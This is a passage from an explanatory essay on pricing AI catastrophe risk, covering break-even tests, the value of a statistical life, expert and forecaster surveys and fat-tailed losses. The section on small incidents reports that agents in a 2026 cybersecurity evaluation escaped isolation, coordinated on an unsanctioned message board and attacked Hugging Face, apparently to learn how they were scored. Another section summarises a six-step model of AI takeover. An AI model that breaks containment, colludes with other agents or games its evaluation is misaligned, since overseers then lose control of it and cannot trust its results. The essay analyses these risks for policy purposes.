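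The case for spending is also weaker for smaller countries, because a national test counts only the nation's own people, even though research that makes AI safer protects everyone. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, and its departments value a prevented death at roughly £2 million. A 0.1-point cut would be worth about £37 billion to Britain after the same discounting. If Britain paid for the whole $10 billion AI programme, it would need a cut of about 0.02 points, some 13 times the American threshold. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost. They give the example of a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of nations. This is sensible if the others pay, but each government has a reason to let another go first.

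### Where the 0.1 points come from

Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point cut with a thought experiment, not a measurement. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call that a low bar.

The picture makes the claim easier to grasp but adds no evidence for it, and it may make the claim look easier to satisfy than it is. On their own figures, a catastrophe is coming in only about 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to stop one of those. To accept the claim, a reader who thinks catastrophe threatens one world in 1,000 would have to believe that the package always works.

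For AI, the missing number is how much protection safety research provides. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers get much more done now that they have current models to work with. Gan finds this encouraging but says it gives regulators no figure to use.

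In Gan's model, the results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. In one scenario, a laboratory must cut the danger from its final model by a factor of 57. If it puts all its computing into safety research, this takes about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes. If the research were half as productive, the same 17 months would cut the danger only seven- or eightfold. Gan chose the assumed productivity to fit the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model cannot be used to determine which productivity is correct.

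Other published figures for risk reduction vary widely. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent while AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at almost everything. The chance falls to about 40 percent under rules that make outside assessors estimate each company's risk and let the government cap it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses both numbers in its own scenario and labels them judgements, not estimates. The fall of 35 percentage points is 350 times the cut that Shulman and Thornley assume. But it comes from regulation, which costs the government little and the companies a great deal, so a finance ministry should not treat it as the return on a grant.

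*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) first assumes, as an earlier paper on human extinction did, that policy halves all man-made risk over the next century, and later tries other values. Its review of the field finds that most studies rely on strong assumptions, simulations or expert opinion because there is no historical record.

Shulman and Thornley respond that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, and that their own best guess is five times the figure they used. The first point is correct for unbiased guesses, but the estimates that reach a finance ministry come mostly from people who want the money, and the most optimistic estimates make the most attractive proposals. An official who funds every programme that passes the test will tend to fund those whose proposers overestimated them.

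### Pricing the death of a nation

The largest losses in the first table come from multiplying a VSL by a whole population. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) explains why this is risky. VSL is estimated from small risks, so it does not show what people would pay to escape certain death. Multiplying it by a country's population can easily give a total above the value of 40 years of national output. The $3.4 quadrillion for the death of all Americans is around a hundred years of US output.

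Martin and Pindyck cite a study in which Hugonnier and colleagues used health and insurance spending by about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million. The same researchers estimated that a person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death "at gunpoint", because people cannot pay more than they have.

Some economists would go further and drop the single figure. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues that using one number for every kind of death is misleading, especially if the amount people will pay depends on how large the change in risk is. Medical researchers often use the cost of a year of healthy life instead, and a common American limit is $50,000. Shulman and Thornley object that this limit dates from the 1990s and that inflation and growth alone would raise it above $100,000.

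The table shows how much the thresholds depend on the value chosen. The package costs $400 billion and the AI share $10 billion. All cuts are in percentage points over a decade.

| Value placed on the lives | Worth of a 0.1-point cut ($ billion) | Cut at which the package breaks even | Cut at which the AI share breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million each, 3% discount rate | 1,610 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
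| $7 million each, 7% (their main case) | 646 | 0.062 | 0.0015 |
| $100,000 per healthy year, 7% | 412 | 0.097 | 0.0024 |
| $50,000 per healthy year, 7% | 206 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| $447,000 each, 7% | 41 | 0.97 | 0.024 |

If the package cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points, it only just passes at $100,000 per healthy year and fails at $50,000, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass. The AI share passes much more easily, because even at the gunpoint value it would have to remove only about 2 percent of the risk that Ord's figure implies.

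The gunpoint value is the wrong one for this decision in any case, because the government is asking Americans to pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, not for an escape from certain death. The cut is about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or one in 18,000 a year, which is close to the changes of around one in 10,000 from which economists derive VSL. The package would cost each American about $1,200, which most people could afford. Martin and Pindyck use the same argument to defend VSL in their work on pandemics, since even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

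The case for using the value of a statistical life (VSL) weakens as the risk grows. If AI carried a 75 percent chance of killing everyone and a policy cut it to 40 percent, a VSL of $10 million would imply that each person should pay $3.5 million for the policy, which almost nobody could afford. VSL therefore suits modest programmes against small risks, but it can't show how much to spend in the most alarming scenarios. For those, economists need to measure the most that people would give up for a stated cut in risk, taking their wealth into account.

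Dread might instead raise the value of a statistical life (VSL). *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) suggested that it could double the VSL for terrorism, and Shulman and Thornley think that preventing a death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic may also deserve a higher value than preventing one on the road. Doubling the VSL halves every threshold in the table. That is a minor adjustment compared with a disagreement over whether a programme removes 10 percent of the risk or 0.01 percent.

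### What passing the test proves

Homeland security spending failed the break-even test, and that result was informative because nobody could believe in the four attacks a day needed to justify the spending. Passing the test is much less informative for AI defences. Any $1 billion programme passes if its backers believe it lowers the yearly chance of national extinction by one in 3.4 million. No evaluator could distinguish a cut that small from no cut at all, so a useless programme could pass as easily as a valuable one.

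Passing the test shows that the spending could be worth its cost if it reduces risk as much as assumed. To check that assumption, the official should ask which disaster the programme would make less likely and at what point it would interrupt the chain of events. If the programme produces a warning, the official should also ask who has to act on it and whether they will.

Even if an AI programme reduces the risk, the same money may save more lives elsewhere. Smoke alarms save a life for about $200,000, so $1 billion spent on them would save 5,000 lives if there were enough homes left to equip. To match that, a $1 billion AI programme would have to cut the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in 68,000, fifty times the cut it needs to break even.

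## Estimating the probability of an event that has not happened

A break-even threshold is useful only if the official can judge whether the actual risk is above or below it. Terrorism analysts can judge this from decades of attack records, but analysts of AI catastrophe have none and use substitutes ranging from opinion surveys to hypothetical disasters priced by insurers.

### Attack counts and insurance prices

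Mueller and Stewart used attacks from 1970 to 2007 to estimate that terrorists kill about one American in 3.5 million each year. Other counts also suggest that the danger is small. State Department figures for international terrorism worldwide averaged 482 deaths a year over several decades, and a separate study covering 1968 to 2006 found an average of 420.

The estimate depends more on which years are counted than on who does the counting. The risk for 2002 to 2016, 1 in 39 million, is 11 times lower, mostly because that period leaves out the attacks of September 2001.

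Insurance prices offer a second estimate, from firms that lose money if they guess too low. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $35 billion, and most then excluded terrorism from their policies. They began covering it again after Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses. By 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the property's value gives a yearly chance of attack of less than 1 in 30,000.

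That division assumes that an attack destroys the whole property. If a typical attack did a tenth of that damage, the same premium would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,200. Insurers can also charge less because the government shares the risk, though their running costs and profit raise the premium. The premium is a rough guide to the chance of an attack, but AI analysts have nothing like it for the worst cases. An insurer could not pay out after a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, so its price for covering one would not be a reliable measure of the risk.

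### The warnings after 2001

Many officials paid less attention to these numbers than to their picture of the enemy. Soon after the attacks, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that the security experts had all expected dozens more such attacks. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had searched for years without finding a true al-Qaeda cell in the United States. Sageman, the terrorism specialist with access to the intelligence, put the group's core at fewer than 150 people.

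The warnings continued anyway. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda's arrangements for a major attack were 90 percent complete. In 2007 the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, said he had a gut feeling that an attack would come that summer. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism coordinator, published a scenario in 2005 with shootings at casinos and theme parks that year, subway bombings in 2006 and missile attacks on airliners in 2007, but nothing like that sequence followed.

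These forecasters' mistakes were all overestimates, and Sheehan, the former New York police official, explained why: "if nothing happens, the exaggerators are rarely held accountable". Some also treated missing evidence as a reason for alarm. In 2005, when the FBI had found no cell, its director, Robert Mueller, said he was very concerned about "what we are not seeing". The Department of Homeland Security avoided being wrong by not giving numbers. John Mueller and Mark Stewart searched its reports for the likelihood of an attack and found only words such as "imminent" and "persistent".

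James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws the same lesson for AI. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* groups the fear of AI with failed predictions such as mass famine and peak oil. One of Lewis's examples weakens his case. He mocks a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and gives the COVID-19 toll as 7 million, which counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021 alone, so the forecast was not far off. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence of a new threat, but they don't show that the threat isn't real.

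### Asking AI researchers

The best-known estimates for AI come from a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures, so using the mean instead of the median can triple an official's estimate of the expected loss.

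The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Some respondents saw a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so respondents were evidently reacting to how vivid the question was.

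Those who answered may also differ from those who did not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took the existential threat for granted. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check cannot show whether worried people in each group were more willing to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began.

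Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5 percent.

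In these estimates, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe harm to something intangible such as democracy, so the percentages are less alarming than they look. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent, which is hard to believe. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but the experts may also have judged each one without considering what their answers implied together. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

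*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the survey question from 241 AI models made by 33 developers. Because the models learned from what people have written, their agreement adds little independent evidence. Named individuals disagree far more, with estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranging from under 0.01 percent (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

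### Forecasters with a track record

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by including people with proven forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on questions about politics and economics. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13 percent, and the specialists put it at 12 percent. Their estimates for extinction were 0.38 percent and 3 percent, respectively.

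In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the 0.12 percent given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

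Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, but they do not settle who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. That rule does well when most of the questions concern rare events, even though it would miss every catastrophe.

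The newest forecasts come from the institute's standing panel, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity:

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
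| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI will improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that within nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Panel members still differ widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

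### From scenarios to numbers

Another approach is to break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided a takeover by AI into six steps, such as people deploying systems whose aims they have failed to align, and those systems then gaining power on a vast scale. He gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The method shows where two people disagree, but small differences at each step compound. Halving each of the six numbers divides the result by 64, to 0.08 percent. Raising them to 90, 95, 70, 90, 70 and 100 percent gives 38 percent.

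In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that different people write the scenarios and assign their probabilities. They took the idea from American terrorism insurance, in which the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario is a car bomb in Atlanta that scatters radioactive caesium over several districts, for which the Treasury specifies the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind.

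Carpenter and colleagues would run the same kind of exercise for AI, in repeated rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
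3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates of disasters that have actually occurred.
4. The agency multiplies frequency by cost for each event, real or imagined, and adds up the results.
5. It publishes the story and the new total, then starts on another story.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that real incidents cost an average of $500 million a year. The underwriters judge that the subway attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, which adds $200 million a year. An analyst who looked only at the record would miss that $200 million, and one who had vaguely foreseen such an attack and allowed for a quarter of that amount would still miss $150 million. The total still excludes events that nobody has imagined, and each round is meant to reduce their number.

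Having different people describe a threat and judge its likelihood addresses the problem that followed 2001, when the same officials did both. Underwriters with no stake in a story can give it a probability close to zero. A good story also suggests a defence by identifying a step at which someone could have stopped the disaster, such as the terrorist's first request to the AI system.

The Treasury precedent supports only half of this plan, because the Treasury asks insurers mainly for loss figures. Estimating the damage from a bomb at a known address is much easier than estimating how often terrorists will set one off. Carpenter and colleagues admit that estimates for imagined events cannot be checked against reality, but they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which did not happen after 2001. If underwriters share a bias, more rounds will add more biased numbers to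 the total, and a frightening story could push it past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. They also point out that an AI system with aims of its own might prefer attacks that nobody had imagined. Their paper is a mathematical argument, and they say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

### What small incidents can show

Smaller incidents provide some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

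The incident disproves any estimate that treats escape from a test, or large-scale cooperation between agents, as practically impossible. It provides much less evidence about the later steps towards a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators learn from near misses by estimating the chance that each would have damaged a reactor core, which they can do because they know how a reactor works. Nobody can yet estimate the chance that 700 agents trying to find out how they are scored would go on to cause a catastrophe.

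Forecasters seem to disagree most about those later steps. The institute's 2026 panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical than the experts about extinction in 2022, were slightly more pessimistic about serious accidents. Some forecasters explained their estimates for the larger catastrophe by writing that they expected earlier disasters to prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

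### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not make these estimates reliable, because errors about very rare events barely affect forecasting scores. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a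 guess, because it owes them reasons they can reasonably accept.

The tournament results support much of this. Defenders of break-even analysis can reply that they need only judge whether the probability is above a threshold, which does not require an accurate estimate. That reply works when everyone's estimate is on the same side of the threshold.

For a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, Shulman and Thornley's values imply that the $10 billion, ten-year AI programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0085 percentage points over the decade. The table shows what a dollar would return under each forecast, with the forecast risk spread evenly over the years to 2050.

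| Forecast of a catastrophe from AI | Chance by 2050 | Chance per decade | Return if the programme removes 10% of the risk | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 0.26% | $3.10 | $0.31 | $0.03 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 1% | 0.41% | $4.80 | $0.48 | $0.05 |
| Specialists, 2022 | 5% | 1.8% | $21 | $2.10 | $0.21 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 5% | 2.0% | $24 | $2.40 | $0.24 |

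If the programme removes 10 percent of the risk, it passes on every forecast, and if it removes 0.1 percent, it fails on every forecast. In both cases the official can ignore the disagreement over probability. At 1 percent, the programme passes on the specialists' figure and fails on the superforecasters', so the official still has to choose between them. An official who took a weighted average of the two 2022 figures would approve the programme once the specialists' figure received just under 40 percent of the weight. The tournament's results do not show whether the specialists deserve that much weight.

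Spreading the risk evenly over time also makes the programme look more worthwhile. The superforecasters gave such a catastrophe only a 0.01 percent chance of happening by 2030. At that probability, the programme would return about 15 cents per dollar spent even if it removed a tenth of the risk. On their figures, the case for the programme depends on today's research still protecting people in the 2040s.

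Small budgets are easier to justify. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' figures and values a 1 percent cut in the risk up to 2050 at $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year. On that basis, a testing centre with $10 million a year has to remove only about one-thirtieth of 1 percent of the risk to be worth its budget. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker against a modest testing budget than against expensive programmes of doubtful effect or restrictions on AI, which can cost the public far more than a grant.

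### Why a quiet record proves less for AI

If an event is equally likely every year and has not happened in 30 years, statisticians can be fairly confident that its yearly chance is below about 10 percent. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of years. Four years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT, is too short a record to confidently rule out a chance of 50 percent a year. It would take about two million years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the risk is below one in 65,000 a decade, the lowest at which the $10 billion programme could pay for itself in Shulman and Thornley's main case.

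Even that calculation assumes that the danger stays the same. This was roughly true for terrorism after 2001, because attackers kept using the same weapons, so each quiet year was some evidence about the next. If the chance of an AI catastrophe was instead 0.01 percent in 2023 and doubles every year, the chance of having no catastrophe by the end of 2026 would be 99.85 percent, almost the same as if AI were harmless. By 2033 the yearly chance would be 10 percent.

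New technology could also make past attack counts a less reliable guide to the risk of terrorism, because those counts reflect what groups could do with older tools. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it extremely unlikely that terrorists could destroy humanity in the near or medium term, since groups with that ambition have never come close to having the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn, however, that biotechnology is lowering the skill needed to engineer a pathogen.

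Anyone could make the same argument about any new technology, so Mueller and Stewart's demand that critics explain what has changed is also fair for AI. Critics can point to abilities that arrived years before most forecasters expected them. These abilities make the absence of past catastrophes a poor guide to future risk, but they are not enough to estimate the probability.

Officials will be able to use the FBI's next annual figures on losses from cyber-enabled crime as an early but rough indication of which set of catastrophe forecasts to take more seriously. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025. The institute's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

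## When possible losses have no upper limit

An official who settled on a probability for an AI catastrophe would still have to decide how large the loss might be. The break-even tables left this question out because they fixed each loss in advance. Real dangers range from expensive to fatal, and the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. If it falls slowly enough, most of the expected loss comes from events that nobody has ever seen, and the estimate depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

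### How the largest losses drive the average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs more than $1 billion, and that the chance of exceeding any larger loss falls as a power of that loss. If the power is 2, the chance falls by a factor of 100 each time the loss grows tenfold. If the power is 1, it falls by a factor of 10, and if the power is 0.5, by a factor of only about 3.

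The effect shows up when the analyst adds the losses in bands. With power 2, disasters costing $1 billion to $10 billion contribute $18 million a year to the expected loss, those costing $10 billion to $100 billion contribute $1.8 million, and each later band contributes a tenth as much as the one before. With power 1, every band contributes $23 million, so the total grows without limit. With power 0.5, the bands contribute $22 million, $68 million, $216 million and so on, so the rarest disasters contribute the most. A pattern of losses has a fat tail when very large losses are likely enough to dominate the average.

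An analyst can keep the expected loss finite by capping the possible loss. The table shows the expected loss per year with caps of $5 trillion, the loss from the most expensive attack in the counterterrorism table, and $3.4 quadrillion, the loss if every American died.

| How fast the chance falls | Ignoring disasters above a $5 trillion cap | Ignoring disasters above a $3.4 quadrillion cap | Counting them as $5 trillion each | Counting them as $3.4 quadrillion each |
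|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power 2 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Power 1 | $85 million | $150 million | $95 million | $160 million |
| Power 0.5 | $0.7 billion | $18 billion | $1.4 billion | $37 billion |

Ignoring a disaster above the cap counts its losses as zero, so the last two columns are better to use. The cap makes no difference with power 2, but with power 0.5, raising it multiplies the expected loss by 26.

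A century of disaster records could hardly show which power is right. All three patterns give the same 1 percent chance of a loss above $1 billion, but losses above $100 billion would happen once in a million years with power 2, once in 10,000 years with power 1 and once in 1,000 years with power 0.5.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about rare disasters produces fat tails by itself. His "dismal theorem" rests on four assumptions:

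1. People dislike risk, and an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Economists measure how fast this happens with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 percent of it.
2. Analysts do not know how widely outcomes can vary, and have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
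3. Their starting beliefs do not rule out any spread, however wide.
4. Nothing else limits how far consumption could fall.

The tail is fat because the spread is unknown. If analysts know the standard deviation of a bell curve, a result five standard deviations below the centre has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have estimated it from ten observations, they must allow for having guessed too low, and the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700. More observations reduce this difference, but the most extreme outcomes always remain more likely than they would be if the standard deviation were known.

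In Weitzman's model, each equal step towards disaster cuts consumption by the same percentage. The value of an extra dollar therefore multiplies at every step, while the probability shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion. The rise in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite, however many observations we have. Read literally, this means society should give up nearly all its income for even a small cut in the danger.

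Weitzman avoided relying on the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value a society places on its own survival, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. He proved that the expected value of the extra dollar grows without limit as the value of survival rises. In one example, a society that values survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption, with risk aversion of 2, would pay up to 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance that a catastrophe ends all life. Nobody knows which multiple is right for a civilisation. The same formula gives 33 percent if survival is worth 100 times consumption, roughly the usual ratio for one person's life, and 98 percent if it is worth 10,000 times.

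He did not think every frightening scenario deserves this treatment. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a giant asteroid strike very low. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. For extreme warming, he thought both the data and the theory were too limited to justify similar reassurance. He listed "runaway computer systems" as a possible catastrophe but felt that climate change was the most critical. By his criterion, AI now looks more like climate change than asteroids, because analysts have neither a record of AI catastrophes nor an established theory of them.

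### What Nordhaus and Pindyck replied

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the main climate models, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) to the idea that an extra dollar could become infinitely valuable. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The formula Weitzman starts from implies that the world should pay even if the chance of a strike were one in a hundred billion billion. No society behaves like this, and few people think one should. The example shows why the formula needs a floor, which Weitzman had supplied, but not where that floor should be.

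Nordhaus also pointed out that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. In his simplified version, the chance of a collapse in consumption falls as a power of its severity, and the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion exceeds the exponent by at least one. He estimated the exponent from ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for declines in general and 2.4 for those of more than 70 percent. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe.

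This evidence is less reassuring for the worst collapses. With a power of 2.4, the threshold for risk aversion is only 3.4, which is within the range of economists' estimates, from about 1.5 to 4 or higher. The countries in the data could also trade with their neighbours and receive aid from them, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

His most useful point for a budget is that the theorem leaves out the effect of any policy. A programme's value depends on how much of the danger it removes. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of asteroid defences, however much they add to the expected loss. The same reasoning ruled out crediting guards and scanners with preventing a nuclear explosion, and it rules out crediting an AI programme with preventing extinction unless it makes extinction less likely.

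In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed what happens when the value of an extra dollar has a maximum. He compared two forecasts of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more by the end of the century. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1 percent in the fat-tailed forecast and 0.67 percent in the thin-tailed one. He assumed that warming of 10°C would destroy 91 percent of consumption, and set risk aversion at 2.

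With no maximum, Pindyck's formula gives an extra dollar an expected value of 13 times today's under the thin tail and an infinite value under the fat one. If the dollar's value stops rising once warming reaches 10°C, the formula gives about 13 times under both. A thin-tailed danger can therefore justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, and with a lower maximum it justifies more. Pindyck added that governments do not need a theorem to justify reducing a threat that could come close to ending civilisation, if it is not wildly improbable and they can do something about it.

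But the maximum still matters a great deal. If the value of a dollar goes on rising until 15°C and then jumps to three times that level, the fat-tailed answer rises from 13 to about 30, while the thin-tailed one stays near 13. Weitzman had expected this, writing that an analyst can always remove the infinity but is left with a large number that depends on a limit nobody understands. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) used a full climate model and supports a middle position. It reports that fat tails strongly affected estimates of welfare, but that the weight given to the future could still matter.

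Pindyck is right to reject an infinite expected loss, but the results of cost-benefit analysis are still sensitive to assumptions about extreme outcomes, as Weitzman argues. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when officials should trust cost-benefit analysis, so they have to check each case.

### Several catastrophes at once

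Willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a given cut in risk, cannot exceed what they have. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 percent of its output to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much to avoid all twelve would take 120 percent of output.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) works out how to choose in such cases. In its smallest example, two disasters will each halve a society's consumption at a known future date unless the society pays to avert them. Consumption is 1 today, and on the future date it will be 1 if society averts both disasters, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and on the future date. Welfare is negative in this example, and numbers closer to zero are better.

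| Choice | Welfare if averting were free | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 | −5 |
| Avert one | −3 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −2 | −4.73 |

Averting either disaster alone is worth 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent, so an official who assessed each separately would pay to avert both. But averting both is worth only 60 percent, not 80. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33 percent of what remains, which is less than the 35 percent cost, so the best choice is to avert one and accept the other.

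Enough small dangers can cause the same problem. Suppose averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should then avert only 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, and only six if it is 4. Martin and Pindyck also give a case with three dangers in which the best choice is to avert two and leave the one whose benefit most exceeds its cost.

A $1 billion AI programme is about one thirty-thousandth of American output, and the ordinary test works well at that scale unless the country is buying a great many such programmes. The interaction between programmes becomes important for proposals that would take one percent or more of national income. Martin and Pindyck have separately estimated that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. An estimate that treats AI as the only danger does not show how much to spend on AI when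 the same income must also pay for protection against pandemics.

### Counting people who have not been born

The $3.4 quadrillion cap counts only Americans alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and counting them removes the cap. If 10 trillion people would otherwise live in the future and each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-3.4-million cut in the yearly chance of extinction would justify spending about $29 trillion a year, roughly the whole of American output. The same cut justified $1 billion a year when only living Americans counted. Assuming ten times as many future people would justify ten times the spending.

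Longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future, reach this result from three premises: the future population could be enormous, its members' lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the last premise because it treats people never existing as a loss.

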